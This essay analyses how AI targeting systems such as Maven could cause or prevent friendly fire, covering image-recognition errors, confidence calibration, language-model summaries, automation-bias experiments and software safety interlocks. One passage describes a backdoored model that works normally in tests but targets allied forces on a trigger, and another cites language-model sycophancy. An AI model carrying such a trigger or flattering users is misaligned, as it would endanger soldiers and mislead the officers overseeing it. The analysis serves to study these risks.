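All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 100,000. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according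 to a Reuters story republished by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Less is public about the machine-learning components of other systems. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control is a prototype that gives units a common pool of data and applications in place of separate command-post programs. Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map that combines reports from troops, drones and other sensors. Ukraine's Avengers software detects military equipment in drone video. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, names Avengers alongside Maven as a platform that brings the steps of targeting together.

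Learned models also steer some attack drones on their final approach. The operator marks an object in the video, and software on the drone follows it by its appearance, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Once the link is cut, a corrected label in the shared picture cannot reach the drone.

| Use | What the model does | How it can endanger a friendly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Finds and labels objects in photographs, video or radar images | Labels an allied vehicle as an enemy type |
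| Data fusion | Estimates whether reports from different sensors match | Attaches an enemy label to a friendly vehicle's track |
| Target ranking | Orders targets and proposes weapons | Moves a mislabelled unit up the list |
| Language-model summaries | Answers questions and writes up detections | Omits a friendly unit or misstates its position |
| Terminal guidance | Keeps a drone on the object its operator chose | Switches to a similar friendly vehicle nearby |

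### A vehicle type without a side

Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, so correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 does not establish which side it belongs to. Suppose a sector contains 300 enemy T-72s and 200 friendly ones, all equally likely to pass the camera. Even if an image-recognition model detects every T-72, 40 per cent of the tanks will be friendly, and software that treats the type as hostile will mark them as enemies. Recognising the type more accurately cannot reduce that error.

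Research on recognising military vehicles seldom addresses which side a vehicle is on. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), the main test in radar recognition for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles. Its labels give each vehicle's type but not its side. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) merged T-72s, Western armoured vehicles and civilian cars into a single class called "vehicle" to test models trained on civilian pictures. They note that a person would still have to judge the threat.

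Other evidence is needed to determine which side a detected vehicle belongs to. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven draws blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The article doesn't explain how the software identifies friendly forces. If the outlines depend on position reports, a friendly unit that stops transmitting would lose its outline, but cameras could still detect its vehicles.

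Before image recognition, a friendly unit that kept radio silence was usually missing from the common operating picture. Now a model can add it as a possible target. This could happen often in a large war. Tollast and colleagues warn that some targets may be close to friendly forces without appearing to be, because dispersed units limit their radio emissions.

### Vehicles missing from the training examples

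Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, argues that training data may not include coalition partners' vehicles. In its hypothetical example, a model labels a partner's T-72 as hostile with 89 per cent confidence. The way classifiers calculate confidence could produce such a result.

Many classifiers choose from a fixed list of types. The model gives each type a raw score z for how well the image matches it, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

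pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose the list has three types of enemy vehicle, and an image gets raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, which give the first type 98 per cent confidence. An allied vehicle that is not on the list matches all three types badly, with scores of −4, −8 and −9. The first type still gets 98 per cent, because the formula that converts scores to confidence depends only on the differences between them. A rule that rejects labels below 90 per cent confidence would accept both labels.

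Shaya tested the effect of gaps in the training examples, using synthetic aperture radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle from several angles. This kind of radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. He trained a network on 30 types at two angles and on the other ten at only one of them, then tested it at the angle those ten lacked. He rotated the groups so that each type lacked the test angle once. For comparison, he trained networks with no examples of any type at that angle.

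| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy when every type lacked the test angle | Accuracy on the missing ten when the other 30 had it | Images of the missing ten labelled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding examples of other vehicles from a particular angle made the network worse at recognising the vehicles it still hadn't seen from that angle. Shaya suggests that it learned to associate how vehicles look from that angle with the types it had seen from there. An army could create the same imbalance by collecting pictures of enemy vehicles from every direction but of its allies' vehicles from only a few.

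That application is an inference, because the experiment used civilian vehicles and a single kind of network. The network had no "unknown" option, so it had to choose one of the 40 types. Shaya calls the resulting errors "confident", but he reports only which type the network chose, not the score it gave that type. An allied vehicle with no training examples at all would be a harder case than the missing ten, because its correct name would not be on the list.

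Because the radar's angle is always known, he proposes having software compare it with the angle of the nearest training image of each candidate type and refer the detection to an analyst if the gap is large. This could catch poor coverage of an allied vehicle, but only if that vehicle already has an entry.

### High scores in familiar conditions

A model can also score well for the wrong reason. Shaya's network identified 99.1 per cent of the MSTAR images correctly. He then trained and tested it on the same images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge. It still scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. The ground in the images differed in some way between vehicle types, and the network had learned to use that difference.

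The newer civilian collection had the same weakness. The network scored 90.8 per cent on complete images and 63.3 per cent on images without the vehicles, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. Shaya also trained the network on two simple scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images of those scenes but 22.8 per cent on three cluttered scenes it had not seen before. Showing the network only the vehicles raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors.

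More training on radar images didn't solve the problem. A model first trained on about 180,000 of them relied even more on the background and scored 16.8 per cent in the unfamiliar scenes. Shaya cautions that the two models' ranking in those scenes depends on how they were trained.

Armies can photograph their own vehicles in depots and on exercise grounds, but they mostly see enemy vehicles in the field, under trees or camouflage nets. A model trained on such pictures might learn to associate treelines with the enemy. It would then be more likely to misidentify a friendly tank as hostile if the tank took cover in a treeline.

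Ordinary cameras have similar problems. Liezenga and colleagues, who work for the Dutch research organisation TNO, European defence companies and other institutes, tested eight families of object detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 new military videos, filmed from the air in France and from the ground in Norway. Trees or rain partly hid some of the vehicles and people. None of the models could have been trained on the footage, because only the project's partners had access to it.

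The models were scored on average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real. A detection counted as correct if its box and the correct box overlapped by at least half the total area they covered. The best model scored 29.3 per cent. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one model's score on the aerial videos from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent. On a stricter measure of overlap, no model exceeded 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air, which make up most of the objects in footage from a high-flying drone.

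These numbers are too pessimistic a guide to deployed systems. The developers had trained the models on civilian images, and some detections failed because the model's box left out a tank's gun barrel that the correct box included. The experiment better supports the paper's conclusion that a military detector still needs military training images.

Darkness also makes recognition harder. In a civilian test reported in *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026), infrared images taken at night made up 21.5 per cent of the images but 53.4 per cent of the errors in recognising a vehicle's make. The model was about four times as likely to get the make wrong in a night image as in other images. It also confused pickups with cars built on the same base, and armies too build quite different vehicles on one chassis.

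*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) concludes from such cases that modern models tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that operators cannot always tell when performance has dropped.

Confidence scores can become misleading even if the images resemble those the model was trained on. A score is calibrated if objects scored at 92 per cent are hostile 92 per cent of the time. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test with equal numbers of friendly and enemy vehicles. A score of 92 per cent then means odds of 11.5 to 1 that a vehicle is hostile. In a sector with ten friendly vehicles for each enemy one, the same evidence gives odds of 1.15 to 1, or a probability of 53 per cent. The screen would still show 92 per cent unless someone corrected the score for the new ratio.

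### Language models and guesses that become facts

Language models now analyse the detections that image recognisers produce. A former chief technology officer for Maven, whom CSIS cites, said the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, detections from another AI system entered Maven, where users could ask a language-model assistant about them.

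A summary has to leave things out, and omissions are hard to notice. If an officer asks an AI system what is near a crossroads and the answer lists six enemy positions but leaves out a friendly patrol, the officer can't tell from the text that anything is missing. On a map, the officer could at least have seen the patrol's symbol beside the others.

A language model can write a wrong coordinate that looks normal. In an eight-figure military grid reference, the first four figures give the distance east in units of ten metres. If the model writes 4732 instead of 4372, the position moves 3.6 kilometres, but the reference is still valid. Software can prevent this error by copying coordinates from the database and letting the model write only the words around them.

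The wording of a question could also affect the answer. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the failures researchers have observed in advanced models. An officer who asks a model to confirm that an area is clear of friendly troops may be more likely to be told that it is than one who asks for a list of every unit nearby. The memo presents this as a plausible risk for military systems but gives no error rate, and nobody appears to have published one for Maven's language tools.

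Probasco and colleagues argue that, without clear limits, operators will give such tools tasks that nobody has tested. Early demonstrations presented something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identified enemy units, analysed intelligence and sent commands to vehicles. A unit might approve an assistant for summarising documents and then find its staff using it to check where friendly troops are.

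Information about uncertainty can also be lost when one program passes its results to another. Suppose a recogniser labels eight vehicles as enemy tanks, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, and a language model then reports "eight enemy tanks" without the probabilities. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight labels are correct is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent. On average, two or three of the vehicles are something else.

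If software saves a guess about the positions of enemy tanks in the shared picture, analysts may later mistake it for an observation. The next morning, a drone films a blurred shape at one of those positions, and an analyst accepts a doubtful detection because he has read that tanks are there. The file now has two sightings, although the second depended partly on the first, much as a relayed track can seem to confirm itself. If developers later use the accepted labels as training examples, the next version of the model may learn the same mistake.

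Fully automatic reporting would make it more important to record where each label came from. SoylentNews, a site that republishes technology news, quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then oversaw part of Maven, on a plan to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. People could still check this intelligence before an attack, but they would need to know whether a soldier saw the vehicle or a model inferred it, and, if it was a model, which one and what score it gave.

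### Ten shooters and one picture

A learned model can spread an error more widely than Patriot did in 2003, because drones, headquarters and several countries' forces can all use the same model. The Small Wars Journal article argues that a mistake in 2003 was confined to a single Patriot battery, whereas a learned model's mistake would recur at every site that runs it. This overstates the contrast, because Patriot's broad classification criteria were not unique to one battery, and operators at three sites accepted the false track that led to the loss of the Navy F/A-18.

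Suppose ten shooters each have a 1 per cent chance of mislabelling a friendly unit. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two make the mistake together is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.004

If ten systems each have a 1 per cent error rate and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong at the same time in about 0.4 per cent of cases. If all ten rely on one picture with the same error rate, all ten will be wrong in 1 per cent of cases.

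| Outcome | Ten independent shooters | Ten shooters with one picture |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mislabels the unit | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least two do | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten do | Practically never | 1% |
| Average number who do | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sharing one picture among ten shooters does not change the average number who are mistaken, but it replaces fairly frequent errors by one shooter with rarer errors by all ten. If any shooter may fire alone, the shared picture is safer, because the chance that at least one shooter is mistaken falls from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent. If two shooters have to agree before either fires, independent pictures are safer, because the other nine can object when one shooter is wrong, whereas an error in the shared picture misleads all ten.

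A shared picture may also be more accurate than any single shooter, because it can combine what all of them see. If combining the evidence reduced its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would do better than independent shooters even under the rule that two must agree. The break-even error rate is about 0.4 per cent, and whether a real system falls below it depends on how much of the error is common to all the sensors.

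Ten drones that run the same recognition model make only partly independent errors. They see a vehicle from different angles, so one may identify it correctly when another fails. But if the training data lacked that vehicle, all ten have the same gap, and a majority vote among them would be poor protection.

An enemy could also exploit a shared flaw. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how someone might tamper with a model so that it works normally in tests but targets allied forces when a particular trigger appears. They cite research suggesting that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, but they give no case of it in a military system. An attacker would first need access to the model or its training data, but a successful attack would expose every unit with that model at once.

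Faster targeting creates more opportunities for error. Whitworth said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If only one recommendation in 10,000 were a friendly unit, a system running constantly at that rate would produce one every ten hours. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) warns that a highly optimised system may keep recommending decisions rapidly after failing to recognise an unexpected event.

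### The case that learned models reduce friendly fire

Friendly fire also happens with older equipment, often because nobody compared two pieces of information that were already available. Software can make such comparisons continuously. Before the 2014 strike in Zabul, the air controller gave a position for the nearest friendly troops that was roughly 400 metres from their last reported position. A program with both positions could have flagged the contradiction immediately.

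Comparing two positions takes only simple geometry. Machine learning would help with the earlier step of turning the radio conversation into text and the text into positions on a map. Transcribing speech and checking it against the system's data might also have helped aboard the *Vincennes*, where crew members called out a falling altitude while the combat system showed the airliner climbing.

Software can also identify stale data better than an operator, who can't keep track of the age of hundreds of friendly positions. A learned model could then predict which road a vehicle has probably taken since its last report. The display would need to give that prediction a different symbol from a real report, because otherwise it would add another guess that looks like an observation.

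Learned models could also recognise friendly vehicles that send no signal. An army is well placed to train them because it can photograph its own equipment, and its allies' with their permission, from every angle and in every season. In Shaya's experiment, the network correctly identified 69 to 86 per cent of images for types with training examples at the test angle, compared with 9 per cent for types without such examples at the largest gap. Even the higher rates are too low to establish a vehicle's identity.

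In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the fighter pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area and misidentified the Black Hawks as Hinds. An image recogniser in the fighters would not have been influenced by that belief, but it might have made the same mistake if its training pictures had shown only Black Hawks without external fuel tanks.

Supporters of Maven argue more broadly that bringing data together gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Reducing the number of transfers should reduce copying errors. According to CSIS, Maven also shows the locations of friendly forces on the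 same screen as the targets. Maven includes a tool to speed up decisions on what to share with allies, which could add some withheld tracks to a partner's picture.

CSIS's evidence for these benefits is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS writes that Maven can accelerate decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no figures for wrong identifications or near misses with friendly units. Part of its account relies on unpublished documents from Palantir, which has an interest in a favourable description.

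Tollast and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that algorithms could in theory identify targets with greater certainty than error-prone people, but find that this vision "remains elusive", partly because it needs strong safeguards. They also note that there is little detailed public data on whether the checks in recent digital targeting were sufficient. It is therefore plausible that AI reduces friendly fire when used for particular tasks, such as detecting contradictory positions, but this is unproven for whole systems.

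The risk depends largely on how the software uses a model's output. If it can use a match with a friendly vehicle only to remove an object from the target list or send it to a person for checking, most of the model's mistakes will spare an enemy. But if it treats the lack of a match as evidence of an enemy, an allied vehicle missing from the training data may be mistaken for an enemy, like an aircraft with a broken transponder.

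## What human approval adds and where it fails

The usual safeguard against a wrong label is to require a person's approval before a weapon fires. The protection this gives depends on what happens if the person does nothing, and on whether the person has any information the software lacks.

### Approving, vetoing and supervising

Under an approval rule, the weapon cannot fire until someone authorises that particular attack, while under a veto rule it fires unless someone stops it in time. Under looser supervision, a person sets limits in advance, such as the area, period and permitted types of target. The supervisor can later change these limits or switch the system off, but may learn of a particular attack only afterwards. Hawley calls approval "in-the-loop" control and uses "on-the-loop", or supervisory, control for both vetoes and looser supervision.

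| Form of control | If the person does nothing | What the person has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No attack | That this target may be friendly |
| Veto | The attack goes ahead | That this target may be friendly, while there is still time to stop |
| Supervision | Attacks continue within the limits | A pattern of errors, or conditions the limits did not allow for |

The default, meaning what happens if nobody decides, matters most when time is short. Suppose software selects friendly units by mistake, and the person has time to decide in half of these cases and recognises 60 per cent of the units in that half as friendly. A veto then stops 30 per cent of the mistaken attacks. An approval rule stops 80 per cent, because it also stops every attack that nobody had time to decide on. It stops half of the attacks on real enemies for the same reason.

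The same weapon can be under different forms of control depending on the target. Brookings cites a US Army manual under which Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only manually, while the system typically engages ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically.

### What the person knows that the software does not

Human approval is an independent check only if the person has evidence that did not come through the shared picture, such as a direct view of the target, a radio call to the unit that may be there, or knowledge of a plan that nobody entered into the system.

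Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and ten are friendly units. The shared picture mislabelled eight of the ten. It was right about the other two, but the ranking software misread it. An officer who checks every target perfectly against the shared picture will find two of the ten. An officer with a separate source that reveals 90 per cent of friendly units will find nine on average.

A person can sometimes infer more from the same display than the software does. An experienced operator may notice that a supposed missile is flying at a jet's usual speed along the route to a friendly airfield. But the operator needs to know how friendly aircraft behave and be in the habit of using that knowledge. According to a CNA report quoted by Brookings, the operator in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny", although Hawley describes that launch as automatic.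 The *Gettysburg*'s crew could have asked the carrier, but they wrongly believed their own links were working.

Software also influences which question the person answers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in their memo that decision-support systems structure a choice before the human is involved. An officer who receives a ranked list, with suitable weapons beside each target, has to decide which to attack and how, and can easily assume that someone has already confirmed every target is an enemy. They add that people more readily accept output that fits their expectations.

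Devitt (2022), writing about harm to civilians, argues that people who cannot critically examine a system's output are not informed enough to be responsible for the result, whatever their formal role in the loop. She expects society to punish the operators anyway, while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

### Hawley's case against relying on monitors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the US Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked how Patriot crews could be alert at the right moment in work he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people cannot reliably do this.

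He argues that automation takes over the actions and leaves the operator to watch, often with more indicators to follow than before. Watching for a rare event is tiring, and attention declines when nothing happens for hours. Because the system is usually right, operators come to trust it and skip checks. When it goes wrong, they notice late and have to work out what is happening before they can decide what to do. They are also out of practice, because the software has been doing the work.

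Hawley concludes that more automation requires more expertise, because an operator who has to correct the software must understand how it reaches its results. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

Hawley supports this general claim with research into automated aircraft and other systems as well as the two shootdowns, which would be weak evidence on their own. His argument applies most strongly to vetoes and supervision, where the person has to notice a problem without a prompt. An approval request gets the operator's attention, but an operator who has approved hundreds of correct requests may stop reading them closely.

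The Army tried some of Hawley's remedies. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he describes five years of work that followed his team's review of the 2003 shootdowns. One result was a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby.

The team also tested a different training method, "deliberate practice", with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. In this method, trainees work repeatedly on problems just beyond their ability, and experts correct them. Hawley wants these problems to include cases in which the system is wrong, so that crews learn from experience when to trust it. The team reported positive results, but the article gives no error rates. Units could buy the extra training equipment afterwards, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which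 the team considered more important.

Hawley says that operators need several years of full-time practice to become competent, longer than the Army usually keeps them in the job. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most are difficult to reproduce.

### Experiments with identification aids

Experiments, unlike accident reports, can measure how often people follow a wrong recommendation. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) reports an experiment in which 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They did this with or without an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The rate of misuse (relying on the aid too much) was 27 per cent, and the rate of disuse (relying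 on it too little) was 13 per cent. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of reliability.

If the students' chance of a wrong answer was 27 per cent when the aid was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right, human review does not always help. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, a student would be wrong in about 14 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.13), compared with 10 per cent for the aid alone. With an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, the student would be wrong in about 19 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the aid alone. A reviewer with no better evidence than the aid can therefore greatly improve on a poor aid but make the results of a good one worse. However, the students only had to find a soldier, not decide which side he was on.

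*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that did ask for a friend-or-foe decision. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

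People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20 per cent of cases. The rate was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The curve is weaker evidence of harmful over-reliance than it appears. A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice could be sensible. Only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly, which leaves few at the top of the knowledge scale.

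Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a visual guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, from the paper's statistical model, was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

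The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that distrust was the more common error. This rejection rate is probably far too high. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, so they received advice in roughly 1,580 easy rounds. The paper's count is almost the same, at 1,592, although random advice should have contradicted the first answer in only half of these rounds. The count therefore seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with, and so rejected no advice.

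The finding about wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice and the civilians 52 per cent. The groups still differed after the model adjusted for these scores, but the surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets were not the first military participants in such research. *Leading the Convoy* compared 29 members of special operations forces with 126 students who had to choose a convoy route when human and automated advice conflicted.

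The cadets' results do not contradict Hawley, who is concerned with long watches in which nothing prompts the operator. The cadets made ten prompted decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the experiment could not test whether people notice a problem that the AI has not pointed out. The AI's advice was also wrong far more often than a deployed system's should be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

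Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes one study in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged.

### How much time is left to check

The time available to check an approaching object is:

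time to check = (detection distance − latest firing distance) ÷ speed − time for tracking and launch

Suppose a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 280 metres per second. The ship must fire before the missile is within 5 kilometres, and tracking and launch procedures take 25 seconds. The crew then have about 46 seconds for checks, enough for two 20-second radio calls if someone answers at once. If the missile first appears at 12 kilometres, they have no time for checks.

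More time helps only if people use it to find new evidence. Over Zabul and at Nasiriyah, people had many minutes and did check, but they asked others who shared their mistaken belief.

When headquarters plan attacks on ground targets, the number of reviewers usually limits how many targets they can check. If it takes five minutes to compare a target with an independent source, one person can check 12 an hour. At Maven's reported capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour, a headquarters would need 84 people who did nothing else. If it had only 20, each reviewer would have 72 seconds per target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend careful review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With three five-minute reviews per target, the headquarters would need 250 people.

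Many recommendations never become attacks, so the real workload may be far lower. Reliable figures for review times are scarce. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven in the war against Iran to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, but they do not say how long anyone spent checking a target. They also think early reports that operators of the Israeli system Lavender had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect.

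Checking only targets that appear close to friendly forces could save staff time, but it would skip the case that most needs checking, which is a target at the position of a friendly unit that the common operating picture no longer shows.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A rule that requires a second source has the best support. The second source can supply evidence that the shared picture lacks, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encouraged users to question advice and verify it independently. The main drawbacks are that the check takes extra time and that a source with a different origin may not be available.

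The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told it was still in testing. The young civilians hardly reacted to the difference. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment shows that cadets pay attention to statements about reliability, but not that such statements improve their decisions. Kahn and colleagues also warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

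The case for showing the age and origin of data rests mainly on accidents and on calculations of how far a unit can move between reports. A note such as "last report four minutes ago" or "one radar, relayed twice" lets the operator see what may be wrong and whom to ask, which a percentage does not. But such notes can clutter a screen with hundreds of tracks. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report, wants displays to convey possible errors without adding to the user's mental load.

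Practice with failed systems most directly addresses the problem Hawley describes. An instructor could switch off a crew's IFF without warning, or feed them an old position, and see how long they take to notice. The trial with the Patriot unit is encouraging, but without error rates it cannot show how much such training helps. The other remedies may still require practice to work. Hawley's team found that design changes meant to strengthen operator control also changed procedures, so crews needed more training to use them.

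### When waiting costs lives

Every check delays the shot, which is dangerous when the track really is a missile. Hawley accepts this and supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive together that operators cannot keep up if they control each engagement. In that situation, he thinks trusting the system too little is as much a mistake as trusting it too much.

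Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how likely the track is to be an enemy. Suppose a 20-second check raises the chance that a real missile gets through from 10 to 30 per cent, and a missile that gets through kills 20 people on average. An attack on a friendly jet kills two, and the check would prevent 90 per cent of such attacks. If p is the probability that the track is a missile:

expected deaths added by the delay = p × 0.2 × 20 = 4p

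expected deaths prevented by the check = (1 − p) × 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 31 per cent. The check saves lives on balance if p is lower, and the crew should fire at once if it is higher. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy, as in Iraq in 2003, p may be only 19 per cent even after an accurate classifier raises the alarm, so a crew should check. Where enemy missiles are common, as in the Red Sea in 2024, firing at once can be the better choice. The calculation treats each track separately, but in a saturation attack, 20 seconds spent on one track leaves less time for the others.

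Lewis suggests making delay less dangerous by putting machines at risk instead of people. An uncrewed system can practise "tactical patience" by moving closer to identify an object before it fires, because only the machine is lost if the object proves hostile. A ship or a Patriot battery has a crew, so it cannot take that risk. But its operators can do some of the checking before an alarm by finding out which friendly aircraft are due back and whether their transponders are working.

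## Rules that block fire on friendly forces

Interdiction logic means software rules that withhold, block or abort an engagement that may strike friendly forces. Without human input, software can take a fraction of a second to compare an aim point with every friendly position it has recorded, and withhold the shot if one is too close.

No military manual or engineering standard appears to use "interdiction" for rules that block fire on friendly forces. To most officers, interdiction means attacking the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Interdiction* (2016) covers the planning of such attacks, and Aftergood (2016), in *Interdiction and Deep Operations*, explains that their purpose is to stop enemy surface forces before they can act effectively against friendly ones. Soldiers usually call the protective rules deconfliction or control measures, and engineers call them interlocks.

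Engineers have long designed blocks against unintended firing. In 1967 a rocket went off on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal* when a pilot switched his aircraft to internal power and a surge reached the firing circuit. NAVSEA's *Integration and Interoperability Fratricide Safety*, from the US Navy's engineering command for ships, recounts that safety engineers joined the design teams after this and other accidents. Many of their methods examine one system at a time. A block on friendly fire is harder to get right because the position reports, the tracking software and the launcher often come from different makers, and the block can fail even when each works as designed.

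### Areas, corridors and lists

A commander can protect friendly forces by drawing lines on a map. A no-fire area forbids attacks on anything inside it, and a flight corridor reserves a route for friendly aircraft. A coordinating altitude separates aircraft by height. Aeroplanes normally fly above it and helicopters below, sometimes with a buffer for small deviations.

Software that enforces these lines has to check the weapon's path as well as its aim point, because a shell can cross a friendly corridor on its way to a permitted target. SimCT's *Action on Violation* describes an artillery simulator that prompts the user when it finds a violation. "Yes" lets the fire mission go ahead, "no" ends it with an error message, and a log records every round that crosses a protected zone. This rule warns the user but does not block the shot, whereas a hard block would require a second person, or a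 change to the zone, before the gun could fire.

A boundary protects people only if everyone agrees on what it forbids. Roberts, Shafer and Pope admit in *Coordination Measures* (2022) that until a few years earlier they misunderstood what airspace measures restrict, even though all three had worked with air operations centres. A programmer with the same misunderstanding would build it into the targeting software.

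Headquarters also keep lists that limit what forces may attack. US fire support doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff separates the no-strike list, which covers protected objects such as hospitals, from the restricted target list, which covers valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. Such lists work best for fixed objects such as buildings, because a friendly platoon could move before anyone read its entry.

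### Positive identification before firing

Outside protected areas, a further rule can require positive evidence that a target is hostile. A target's failure to answer an identification query must not count as such evidence. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, an account of a US demonstration in 1999, describes devices that query a target along the line of the gunsight. They mark the target as friendly if it replies and leave it as "unknown" if it doesn't.

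The next rule determines whether the software may fire on an unknown track. It must hold fire if the rule permits fire only on hostile tracks, but it may fire if the rule only forbids fire on friendly ones.

The demonstration also included "don't shoot me" systems, which send a query in all directions and use satellite positioning. They suit cases where the shooter has correctly identified an enemy but doesn't know that a friendly vehicle is beside it. They still depend on the friendly crew having a working radio, so the lack of a reply again doesn't rule out a friendly vehicle.

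### How far away is far enough

A distance check asks whether any friendly unit could be close enough to the aim point to be hurt when the weapon lands. The protected radius R around each unit's last reported position is:

R = weapon effect + position error margin + speed × (report age + time of flight)

Suppose a shell can injure people 150 metres from where it lands, and possible errors in the aim point and the friendly position add up to 50 metres. The friendly vehicle can drive at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), its last position is 60 seconds old and the shell takes 30 seconds to arrive:

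R = 150 m + 50 m + 10 m/s × (60 s + 30 s) = 1,100 m

If the software ignores movement, the radius is only 200 metres. The rule would then allow fire when a vehicle was last reported 700 metres from the aim point, even though the vehicle could reach that point 20 seconds before the shell.

The formula assumes that the vehicle drives straight towards the aim point at full speed, which it seldom will. Software could shrink the zone by using the road network or the vehicle's last heading, but it would then rely on a guess about where the crew went.

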